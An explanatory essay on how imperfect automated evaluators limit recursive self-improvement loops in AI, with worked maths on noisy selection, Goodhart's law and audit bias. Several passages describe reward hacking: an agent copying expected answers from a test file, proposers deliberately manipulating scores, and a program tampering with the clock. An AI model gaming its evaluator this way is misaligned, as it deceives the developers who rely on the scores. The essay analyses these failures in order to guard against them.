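# Do automated evaluators limit recursive improvement in AI?

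## How a search loop depends on its evaluator

In a search loop, a computer system repeatedly proposes candidates, scores them and keeps some for the next round. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use such loops to write faster programs, look for mathematical constructions and, increasingly, improve AI systems themselves. Improving AI systems this way could lead to recursive improvement, in which each gain makes the system better at producing further gains. An automated evaluator usually supplies the scores, since people couldn't read thousands of candidates themselves. Because the scores determine which candidates the loop keeps, a poor evaluator may hold the whole process back, though researchers disagree about how much.

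A coding agent, which is a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands, might be used to improve a program that reads dates out of text. The agent changes a few lines, and a test suite runs the new version on 40 sample inputs whose right answers a programmer has written down. If the old version got 31 right and the new one gets 34, the new version becomes the starting point for the next edit. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who build such systems at Cambridge and elsewhere, describe the same cycle for an agent that edits its own code.

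The agent here is the proposer, and each edited program is a candidate. The test suite is the evaluator, a term for anything that turns a candidate into a score. The 34 out of 40 is the development score, which the loop uses to choose between candidates. The program's owner cares instead about true quality, which is how well the program reads dates, including dates that nobody thought to put in the tests. To estimate it, she would need an audit, say on 200 fresh dates that played no part in the loop's choices.

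Suppose the next edit raises the score to 37. The test suite would return that score whether the edit fixed the handling of leap years or copied three expected answers out of the test file. Copying the answers would be reward hacking, which means raising the score without raising true quality.

Working systems follow the same basic loop, with more parts. Users of AlphaEvolve, Google's program-search system, supply a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluation function, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use it for mathematics. A person has therefore defined what counts as better before the run begins. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes the cycle that follows. The system draws a parent program from a database and builds a prompt from it, together with earlier programs and their scores. Language models return an edit, the evaluator scores the resulting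 child program, and the database ranks it by measures such as score and diversity, deleting some programs when space runs out. Because the scores help determine which programs survive and also go back into the prompt, a misleading score distorts both the selection of programs and what the models try next.

Some developers add a check for candidates that exploit the evaluation function. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second agent reviews candidates and rejects those that do. This helps only to the extent that the second agent can recognise exploits, and it is also an evaluator that makes errors.

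### Revising an answer, improving a system, improving the improver

People use "self-improvement" to mean several different things. A chatbot that drafts a translation, criticises it and writes a better one has revised a single output. The gain doesn't carry over to translations in later conversations.

When a system persists across tasks, its developers or the system itself may change the model's weights or its harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory around a model that make it an agent. Every later task then benefits. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts methods partly by how long their changes last, from revised outputs that last only for one episode to harness changes that accumulate indefinitely.

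But lasting improvement need not be recursive. If an AlphaEvolve run finds a better data-centre schedule, Google gains the schedule but AlphaEvolve itself doesn't change. Improvement becomes recursive when the part that makes the changes gets better at making them. *Hyperagents* (2026) separates the two kinds of improvement experimentally by comparing two versions of its system. One freezes the procedure for proposing modifications at its initial state for the whole run, and the other can modify that procedure. A gain that appears only in the second version comes from improving the procedure. Recursive improvement can also happen indirectly, which is harder to isolate. Chen and colleagues point out that AlphaEvolve's faster matrix-multiplication code went back into Google's AI infrastructure, where it may help produce the next model.

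The survey distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external standard. An agent that rewrites its own code to do better on an unchanging benchmark is recursive in the ordinary sense, but it counts as bounded here because the benchmark is a fixed external standard. Nearly all the papers in the survey describe bounded self-refinement.

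The evaluator's mistakes do more damage later in this series. Accepting a bad revision spoils one translation, while accepting a bad change to a harness spoils every task until someone removes the change. Accepting a bad change to the improver can also lower the quality of later changes.

### From proof to measured scores

The idea of recursive improvement is much older than current AI systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". This version of the argument doesn't address how the machine would determine whether a new design was better.

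Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the strictest possible answer. His Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will help. It starts with two components, an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also carries axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what is known of its environment, and a utility function. In the typical case utility is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

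u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's current state, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each time step, t is the present and T is the end of the machine's life. The proof searcher generates pairs of replacement programs and candidate proofs until it proves that switching to a replacement now gives higher utility than keeping the current code. The machine then runs the replacement, which may overwrite the proof searcher too.

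In this comparison, the value of leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding something better by continuing to search, so the machine does not accept a rewrite just because it offers a small gain. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and resources. However, the machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that any sound formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would run out of time long before it reached that limit.

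Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proof that a change will help is out of reach for present AI systems. For example, a new testing tool that suits a coding agent in one setup may confuse it in another, and no theorem establishes which will happen. Their system, like the later Huxley and Red Queen Gödel machines, replaces the proof with a measured score. They explicitly assume that a better score on coding benchmarks indicates better coding ability, and hence a better ability of the agent to modify itself.

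The trade-off is between two errors that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes: accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) and rejecting a right one (a false negative). If its axioms are true, the Gödel machine never makes the first error, but it makes the second so often that nobody can use it. A benchmark accepts many more real improvements, but it also accepts some that are not real, so its false-positive rate, the share of bad candidates it accepts, becomes a concern.

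### From proof checkers to the model's own confidence

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability, with proof checkers at the top, followed by execution and tests, learned judges, and the model's own confidence. They find that loops with higher-ranked evaluators show stronger improvement, but they call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ranking with more levels in the middle, for simulation, reproducing a reported result, and running a laboratory protocol with an instrument.

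A proof checker verifies that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. It cannot accept an invalid proof unless the checker has a bug. But it can accept a valid proof of a formal statement that differs from what the mathematician meant, and it doesn't test whether the theorem was worth proving.

Running a program gives a different kind of evidence. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve's evaluator is deterministic code that runs each program and gives it a score. For some problems, that score captures nearly everything that matters. If the task is to fit eleven unit hexagons into the smallest possible outer hexagon, the size of the outer hexagon is exactly what the mathematician wants to reduce. The date reader's 40 tests cover only a sample of an unlimited range of inputs, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong. Execution can therefore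 be almost as dependable as proof or much less dependable, depending on how much of the goal the test leaves out.

Simulators and physical measurements are used to evaluate designs for things in the physical world. A search may find designs that score well only because the simulator omits some physical effect. Physical measurements include such effects but are subject to instrument error and unrepresentative conditions. Chen and colleagues describe verification for robots as expensive, noisy and slow. Tan and colleagues put simulation well above instruments on their ladder. This makes sense if the ladder ranks how easily a loop can obtain a score, but it would be odd as a ranking of closeness to the truth, since a working bridge is better evidence for a design than a simulated one.

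A learned judge is a trained model that grades candidates, such as a reward model or a language model with a marking scheme. It can grade essays, designs and arguments, which no test suite can. The survey reports that language-model judges agreed with people roughly 80% of the time in early work on the method, but also that they had several biases. Their verdicts depended on the order in which answers appeared, and they favoured longer answers and answers they had written themselves. The agreement was also measured on a particular collection of answers. A search loop selects whatever scores highest, which changes the kind of candidates the judge sees. This change is called distribution shift, and the judge may agree with people less often after it.

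The easiest evaluator to use is the model's own confidence or critique, but it tends to miss the mistakes the model is sure about. In Chen and colleagues' Mirror Loop experiment, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, across four families of tasks, with no outside check. Informational change per round fell by 55%. Adding a single verification step in the third round made it rise again. The experiment measured change rather than improvement, so it is stronger evidence that unaided self-critique becomes repetitive than that the checked work was good.

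Human judgement is hard to place on this scale. People are slow and expensive, they tire, and two experts may grade the same work differently. But researchers use human ratings to train and test learned judges, and people write the test suites and choose the theorems. Human involvement in the loop also varies. A person may review every change, use an automated score to select changes and inspect only the results before release, or, in a fully closed loop, do neither.

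### Legible scores and what stands in their way

A score is legible when it takes few resources to produce, is quick and repeatable, and is close to true quality. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei gives a similar list for tasks on which AI is easy to train: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed. Ranking matters a great deal to a search loop. If the date reader's tests returned only "all correct" or "not all correct", they would not show the step from 31 to 34.

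Wei's verifier's law holds that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed. But, as he notes, a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so there are few that could show how AI performs on hard-to-verify tasks. His observation that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it beforehand is better supported. For example, an answer key lets a grader simply look up the correct answers, and a broad set of test cases lets people check code without reading it.

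Quality is hard to treat this way when it is ambiguous, meaning that informed people disagree about which candidate is better and no further measurement would settle the matter. Whether a research idea is good is such a question, although one part of it, soundness, is tractable. Chen and colleagues cite SoundnessBench, which pairs 1,099 research proposals, reconstructed from submissions to a machine-learning conference, with the reviewers' scores for soundness. Twelve leading models all judged the proposals too optimistically. But a sound proposal can address a dull question, and soundness scores do not help anyone decide which questions are worth answering.

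Quality is delayed when people agree on how to measure it but must wait too long for the result. For example, it takes five years to learn whether a drug still helps patients after five years. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to check. Running many trials in parallel tests more candidates in each round but doesn't shorten the round, so a hundred successive five-year rounds would still take 500 years. In practice, a loop would have to use an early sign, such as a blood test after a month, and its success would depend on how well that sign predicts the long-term outcome.

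Quality is multi-dimensional when it has several components and no agreed rule for combining them. Code, for example, should be correct, readable, secure and maintainable. A loop that scores only correctness can make the other three worse, and if it scores all four, someone must decide how much readability to give up for a small gain in security. Iacob and colleagues give an example in which the ranking of commercial models depended on the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with tasks rewritten to prevent memorisation, while Anthropic's Claude did better on FrontierCode, which tests whether a maintainer could merge the code into a project.

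### Three meanings of "limit"

The claim that evaluators limit improvement can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

A ceiling is a level of true quality that the loop does not pass however long it runs. Once the date reader scores 40 out of 40, a better version cannot score any higher, so selection stops. Iacob and colleagues, whose own system tries to raise the ceiling by improving the evaluator during the search, hold that an agent can only get as good as the test that scores it. This is slightly too strong, because a program that passes all 40 tests may well handle thousands of other dates. A lucky edit may make it better still, but the loop has no basis for keeping that edit over any other that also passes all 40.

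Noise and delay in an evaluator slow the search loop without stopping it, so each gain takes more time or computing power. If repeated runs of a test give varying results, the loop must average them, and halving the random error takes about four times as many runs. More computing power can make up for noise, but a five-year wait for results from patients is much harder to shorten.

A loop progresses in the wrong direction when its score rises while true quality falls. For example, an edit might make the date reader guess whenever the text is unclear. It would then pass two more tests but fill the owner's records with false dates. Extra computing power makes this worse because the loop finds such edits faster. Even with an accurate score and no cheating, a loop can go wrong by continuing to optimise an objective that is no longer worth pursuing, which Chen and colleagues call frame lock-in.

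These cases can't be told apart from the development score alone. A flat curve may mean a ceiling or a slow stretch before the next gain, while a rising one may mean that true quality is improving, getting worse, or no longer changing. To find out, the owner of the date reader would have to go back to her 200 fresh dates. For a drug or a research idea, an equivalent audit may be as hard to obtain as the legible score was.

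## Theory: what happens when a loop selects on an imperfect score

The owner of the date reader cannot measure true quality while her loop is running, but she can work out how much a given amount of scoring error should hold it back. The usual starting point is to split each score into two parts:

r = u + e

Here r is a candidate's development score, u is its true quality and e is the evaluator's error on that candidate. The loop can use only r to choose between candidates. The error may include noise, as when a test passes on one run and fails on the next, and fixed faults, such as a judge's preference for long answers.

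### Choosing the best of many candidates

Suppose the proposer produces N edits to the current system, and let u be the change in true quality from each edit. Assume that u follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average edit then makes no difference, and about one in six improves the system by more than one unit. Assume the evaluator's error is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and independent of u, so the evaluator is no more likely to overrate good edits than bad ones.

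The loop keeps the edit with the highest score. Because the variances of independent quantities add, the scores have variance 1 + s². The highest of them is on average m_N × √(1 + s²), where m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Only part of that score is quality. Since both parts are normal, quality's expected contribution equals its share of the variance, so E[u | r] = r / (1 + s²). Multiplying the two expressions gives the expected true quality of the winner:

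E[u of the winner] = m_N / √(1 + s²)

With 100 candidates, m_N is 2.51, so a perfect evaluator would yield a gain of 2.51. An evaluator whose errors are as large as the real differences between candidates (s = 1) would yield a gain of 1.77.

Generating more candidates does little to make up for a bad evaluator, because m_N grows very slowly, from 3.24 for a thousand candidates to 3.85 for ten thousand. If s is 8, the expected gain from a hundred candidates is 0.31. Increasing the number of candidates to ten thousand raises the gain to 0.48, while halving the error instead raises it to 0.61.

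Still, under these assumptions selection always helps on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, obtain the same fraction, 1 / (1 + s²), for a loop that accepts everything above a high threshold. They call this a benign case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Raising the threshold keeps raising the average true quality of the accepted candidates, even though at very high thresholds the score hardly separates the better ones from the worse.

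Selection can lower quality if the judge's error depends on quality. Suppose a judge scores confident answers higher, and confident answers in this field tend to be worse. If ρ is the correlation between quality and error, the same derivation gives the top-scoring candidate an expected true quality of m_N (1 + ρs) / √(1 + s² + 2ρs). With s = 2 and ρ = −0.6, that is −0.31 for 100 candidates, so picking an edit at random would do better. Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow for correlation, but they assume that true quality varies more than the error does, which rules this case out.

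### Five rounds with a growing error

Now suppose the loop runs for five rounds with 100 new candidates in each, and s doubles every round as the candidates become less like those the builders used to develop the evaluator.

| Round | Error (s) | Expected true gain | Expected reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.24 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.77 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.12 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.61 | 10.3 |
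| 5 | 8 | 0.31 | 20.2 |

The reported gain is the winner's score, m_N × √(1 + s²), which is 1 + s² times the true gain. That factor is 1.25 in the first round and 65 in the fifth. Anyone watching only the development score would think the loop was accelerating. After five rounds, the reported gains total about 42.5, but the system has improved by about 6.1.

The doubling is an assumption chosen to make the pattern easy to follow, and the outcome depends heavily on it. If s stayed at 0.5, five rounds would bring a true gain of 11.2. If s doubled forever, each gain would eventually be half the one before, and the total would never pass a ceiling of about 6.4. If s instead rose by 0.5 each round, the gains would still shrink, but their total would grow without limit. Finding out which case is realistic requires measuring how the error grows, because the formula does not determine it.

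The first of two reasons to expect some growth is that labels are scarce after distribution shift, so a learned judge has to extrapolate from examples that people graded earlier. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes optimisation as pushing a system out of the range in which the score and the goal were correlated, into a region that may behave very differently. A test suite can have the same problem even when nothing is trained. The 40 dates were a fair sample of the mistakes that early versions made, but a much-edited version may make mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

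The other reason is that selection favors overrated candidates as well as good ones, and the winner is usually a bit of both. In the first round, error makes up 0.56 of the winner's expected score of 2.80. If that error is noise, it doesn't carry over to the next measurement. But if it comes from a feature that the evaluator consistently overrates, the next round's candidates inherit the feature, because they start from the winner. Over repeated rounds, the candidates therefore concentrate where the evaluator overrates them most. Averaging repeated scores reduces noise but not this kind of error.

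### Evaluators that only accept or reject

Many evaluators return only a pass or a fail. For these, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an accepted answer is correct. Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 5% of 10,000 attempts are correct, it accepts 450 of the 500 correct answers and 475 of the 9,500 wrong ones, so 49% of accepted answers are correct. If only 1% of attempts are correct, it accepts 90 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so 15% of accepted answers are correct.

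The evaluator is equally accurate in both cases, but correct answers are rarer in the 1% case. They probably also become rarer as a search loop runs, since the easy improvements tend to come first. Accepting more of the correct answers would hardly help. Even if the evaluator accepted all of them, an accepted answer in the 1% case would be correct only 17% of the time. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1% to bring that figure back to 49%.

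Making more attempts doesn't help either. A loop that keeps trying until something passes will eventually get an accepted answer, but that answer is still correct only 49% or 15% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that this limits accuracy no matter how much computing is used. The paper tested this on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, using each benchmark's own tests as the evaluator and much larger test sets as the audit. Weaker models produced a higher share of false positives. For example, one solution was supposed to return the positive numbers from a list but wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Even with unlimited attempts, several of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strong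 model in the comparison.

The best number of attempts can be very low when wrong answers are penalized. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct accepted answer a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. With a penalty of 4, five attempts or fewer were best for all four models they plotted, even though computing was treated as free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. Accepted answers also got worse as attempts went on, because a model solves the easy tasks quickly and the later attempts all go to hard tasks, where a passing answer is more likely to be wrong. For some model families, though, the false-positive rate rose only gradually, and with low penalties many more attempts were worthwhile.

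These numbers come from 2024 models and short exercises, and a minority of tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect. The ceiling follows from the arithmetic, but only for a fixed proposer and a fixed evaluator. If a loop teaches the proposer to get 5% of attempts right instead of 1%, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 15% to 49% with the same evaluator. A second check also helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Running the same test suite twice doesn't help, because it passes the same wrong answers again. Requiring two independent checks, each with the rates above, would make an accepted answer correct about 94% of the time in the 5% case and 77% in the 1% case.

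### Rare but enormous errors

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large. Suppose instead that the evaluator has a bug that adds a huge bonus of random size to one candidate in a thousand, whatever its quality, and that s is otherwise 0.5. Among 100 candidates, there is about a 10% chance that at least one triggers the bug. Such a candidate wins, and its expected true gain is zero, so the overall expected gain drops from 2.24 to about 2.0. Searching more candidates lowers it further, to about 1.1 with a thousand. With ten thousand, some candidate almost certainly triggers the bug, and the expected gain is close to zero instead of the 3.4 it would have been without the bug.

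A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When two such quantities add up to a very large total, one of them is nearly always enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* to prove how strong selection affects quality, assuming that error is independent of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the acceptance threshold eventually brings the expected quality of accepted candidates back down to the average of all candidates. If the error's tail falls off fast enough and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of accepted candidates instead rises without bound.

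They also show that a common safeguard fails in the heavy-tailed case. Developers who train a language model against a learned judge usually penalise it for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to each output. Suppose an output has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing and a score of a million. Training that raises its chance to one in a thousand lifts the average score by about 1,000, but the penalty is tiny because the two models still behave identically 99.9% of the time.

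To see whether real evaluators have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models. They scored random strings of tokens and text from a chat model, and searched for inputs with extreme scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed too. They also think the independence assumption probably fails in practice. Learned judges may be less worrying than direct measurements of performance. A score out of 40 cannot have a heavy tail, but a measured speed-up can, because a program that tampers with the clock may appear to run a million times faster.

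Under the independence assumption, the worst outcome is that selection becomes useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law and reserve the strong form for cases in which optimising the score does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form, in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst candidates. As the threshold rises in this example, expected quality falls to its minimum. Within the heavy-tailed family they studied, quality fell faster when the tail was lighter, because of the way error and quality were linked, so heavier tails are not always worse.

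### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can make a score diverge from the goal it stands for: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each mechanism needs a different fix.

The regressional kind arises whenever score and goal are imperfectly correlated, and the best-of-N formula describes it. *Embedded Agency* suggests that it is the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. Someone who knew that s was 8 in the fifth round could divide the reported gain of 20.2 by 65 to get the true expected gain of 0.31. But dividing every score by 65 leaves the ranking unchanged, so the loop still picks the same candidate and gains the same 0.31. The correction improves the choice only if s differs between candidates and the size of the differences is known. The loop can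 then discount high scores more heavily for unfamiliar candidates than for familiar ones.

In extremal failure, a relationship that held for ordinary candidates no longer holds for extreme ones. This is the distribution shift in the five-round example. It is harder to anticipate because data from ordinary candidates may show no sign of it. The obvious remedy is to get fresh labels for the new kind of candidate, if someone can supply them.

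In causal failure, the score tracks a feature that correlates with quality but does not produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how true quality changes as a search optimises a learned judge's score, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a judge may learn to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no more informative. A researcher can check for this by adding empty sentences to some answers and seeing whether their scores rise.

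Adversarial failure means that the proposer manipulates the score. The formulas above don't cover it because they assume that errors aren't deliberate, and a proposer that understands the evaluator can create them on purpose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left it out on the grounds that the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and warned against extrapolating its results to stronger models. Better labels do little to prevent this kind of failure. The developer has to keep the proposer away from the test file, the clock and anything else that determines the score.

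### Gains that come from selection alone

A loop can report progress even when none of its proposals improves on the starting system. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates how much progress such a loop would report. The paper's loop scores a starting system and then 99 proposals in turn, and accepts a proposal whenever its score beats the current best. Every proposal has the same true quality as the starting system, and the scoring errors are independent draws from one distribution.

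The loop accepts a proposal only when its score is the highest so far. The second score has a one-in-two chance of being the highest so far, the third one in three, and so on. The expected number of acceptances is therefore 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the final score exceeds the first by 2.51σ on average. If σ is two points, the developer would report a gain of about five points from a loop that made no real improvement. An unbiased audit would find no gain on average.

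Acceptances also become rarer over time, with 2.9 expected from the first 25 proposals and only 6.5 from the first thousand. A search that found real improvements but was running out of easy ones would show a similar pattern, so this pattern is no evidence of progress. A control run of the same loop with shuffled scores would measure how much apparent gain selection produces by itself. Developers can also adopt promotion rules that limit false acceptances.

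Real loops fall both above and below this benchmark. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that errors are correlated when every candidate answers the same test questions. If the evaluator overrated all versions by exactly the same amount, the loop would accept nothing. So 4.2 is a reference point for judging a claimed success, and it would be wrong to subtract it from the number of accepted changes in a published run.

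Their other result concerns the audit. Fresh tasks are not enough to make an audit independent if the grader makes the same mistakes as the judge inside the loop. They split the judge's error into a systematic bias b and noise, and let λ stand for the share of that bias that the auditor has too. An auditor with unrelated errors has λ = 0, and the same judge used in the same way has λ = 1. Provided the auditor's remaining errors average out to zero, then on average:

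audited gain − true gain = λ × (b of the final system − b of the starting system)

In the five-round example, the scores overstated the true gain by about 36.5 units. If all of that was systematic bias, a mostly independent auditor (λ = 0.2) would report a gain of about 13.4 when the true gain was 6.1. The auditor's figure would be more than double the true one because five rounds of selection had increased the bias that the two graders share.

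Choosing an auditor from another company does not guarantee a low λ. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a self-play experiment in which judges from other model families accepted the same false positives that the loop's own judge had learned to accept. Estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as an executable check or a panel of experts with measured agreement. Open-ended work often has no such reference.

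### What an automatic gate cannot guarantee

These results all concern particular kinds of error, which leaves open whether a good enough evaluator could avoid error altogether. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no evaluator can do so in full generality. They treat an AI system as a program and the evaluator as a gate, a procedure that takes the current program and a proposed replacement, always finishes, and outputs yes or no. A gate is sound if it never accepts a replacement that is no better, and complete if it never rejects one that is better. No gate is both sound and complete, although either property is easy to achieve alone, by rejecting everything or accepting everything.

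The proof constructs a candidate program that the gate misjudges. It defines a program as good if it outputs 1 on a certain input and bad otherwise, including if it runs forever, and it assumes the current program is bad. The candidate runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate has therefore either accepted a bad program or rejected a good one. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

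A similar construction defeats a gate that only has to find some improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, even if the gate can read the code that generates the list. Adding randomness doesn't help either, at least if the gate must be right with probability two-thirds on every pair of programs, because a deterministic program could simulate all its coin flips and compute the majority answer. Hiding the gate's code makes the candidate it fails on harder to find, but that candidate still exists. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not the kind of procedure it covers.

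The proof requires that programs have no time limit and that candidates can depend on the gate's verdict. Moser and colleagues show that the guarantee is restored by limiting how long each candidate may run, how many candidates are proposed, and how long each takes to generate. The gate can then run every candidate and compare the results. The self-reference trick fails because the gate takes longer than any candidate is allowed to run, so a candidate that tries to run the gate times out.

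However, the restored guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. A system might solve ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the timeout, so that its measured score is 0. If an update brings one task within the time limit and breaks another, the score rises to 1, but the number of tasks the system can solve falls to nine. After five such updates, the measured score is 5 and the system can solve only five tasks, even though the gate correctly accepted each update for raising the measured score. A single evaluation with a longer timeout would reveal the loss.

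This second result seems more useful in practice. Nearly all working loops already have timeouts and finite budgets, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It proves that each gate has some candidate that defeats it, but not how often a proposer would find one. Moser and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out self-improvement or good gates for restricted settings. The problem in the timeout example arises without paradox or cheating, because the score leaves something out.

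### Loops whose outside signal fades

At the other extreme is a loop with no evaluator at all, in which a model trains its successor on its own output. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show why this has no reason to improve anything. If Q is the distribution of the old model's outputs and R that of the new one, the standard training loss is

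H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term is the entropy of Q, which the new model cannot change. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero only when R equals Q, so a perfectly trained successor is a copy of Q.

With finite samples, the copy loses diversity on average. In the simplest model, each generation draws N samples from the previous one and uses their frequencies as its new probabilities. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, is multiplied by 1 − 1/N on average each generation. With 100 samples per generation, half the diversity is gone after about 69 generations.

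An outside signal changes this. If each generation mixes a share α of a fixed outside distribution P with a share 1 − α of the current model, the model's distance from P is multiplied by 1 − α each generation. Zenil and colleagues show that α doesn't have to stay above a fixed minimum for the model to converge on P. It can shrink toward zero, as long as the shares from all generations add up to infinity. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the distance after t generations is 1/(t + 1) of the original. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and the distance never falls below half of the original. With finite samples, the model still converges if the number of samples also grows fast enough for the correction from P to outweigh sampling noise.

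The paper's subtitle makes a stronger claim, that self-improvement is "not near" unless systems also construct and test explicit models, such as programs or equations. The algebra doesn't establish this because it covers loops that only imitate themselves, and Zenil and colleagues agree that an outside signal need not be data. A chess program can generate every game it learns from, because the rules of chess still determine who won. A proof checker or a running-time measurement provides the outside signal in other search loops. The mixing model also assumes that P is the right target. If P instead reflects a flawed judge's preferences, the same calculation shows the trained model converging on those preferences, including the judge's mistakes.

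## Theory: ambiguous, delayed and multi-dimensional quality

The formula r = u + e applies only if each candidate has a single true quality u that an audit could measure quickly. Research papers don't fit these conditions well. Experts may disagree about a paper's quality, its influence takes years to become clear, and it may combine original ideas with careless experiments. A loop that tries to produce better papers therefore has to use substitutes for u.

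### Raters who disagree

Psychologists have a standard theory of how far to trust a measurement that varies from one occasion to the next, which Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017) set out in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*. The theory splits a rating X much as r = u + e splits a score, except that the "true score" T is the average rating an item would get if people rated it many times under the same conditions. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from T:

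R = var(T) / var(X)

Nobody can observe T, but R also equals the correlation between two equally good, independent ratings of the same items, which is easy to compute.

Now suppose someone tests an evaluator by comparing its scores Y with these ratings. If the evaluator's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, its correlation with the ratings equals its correlation with T multiplied by √R. No correlation can exceed 1, so

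corr(Y, X) ≤ √R

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice collected the data needed to estimate R for their reviewers, by giving about a tenth of submissions to two committees that worked independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the 2014 experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the larger 2021 experiment.

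| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Splits expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | 50.6% |
| Correlation between average scores | 0.55 | 0.586 |

Some of these splits were over borderline papers. If a near miss counts as agreement, the 2021 figure drops to 16.0%. But the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, all of which were counted as agreements. Without them, the committees split on 26.6% of papers.

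With R = 0.586, the ceiling √R is 0.77. A learned judge that exactly predicted the average committee's score for every paper would still correlate at only 0.77 with one committee's scores. R equals 1 / (1 + s²) in the best-of-N formula, so picking the best of 100 papers by one committee's scores would gain 1.92 units of T, against 2.51 for a perfect evaluator.

This cap limits the correlation a test can measure, so the judge may be more accurate than it appears. A model trained on thousands of reviews can average out the quirks of individual reviewers and predict T more accurately than any single committee does. Dividing the measured correlation by √R corrects for the raters' noise, so a measured correlation of 0.6 implies about 0.78 with T. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the psychologist Charles Spearman's general formula for when both measures are noisy.

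Some judges are already close to such a cap. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models give up their position when someone argues against it, measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people labelling the same 30 items had a kappa of 0.395, while the learned judge's kappa with people was between 0.405 and 0.469. Thirty items are too few for a precise comparison, but labels like these would make it hard to show that a new judge was better.

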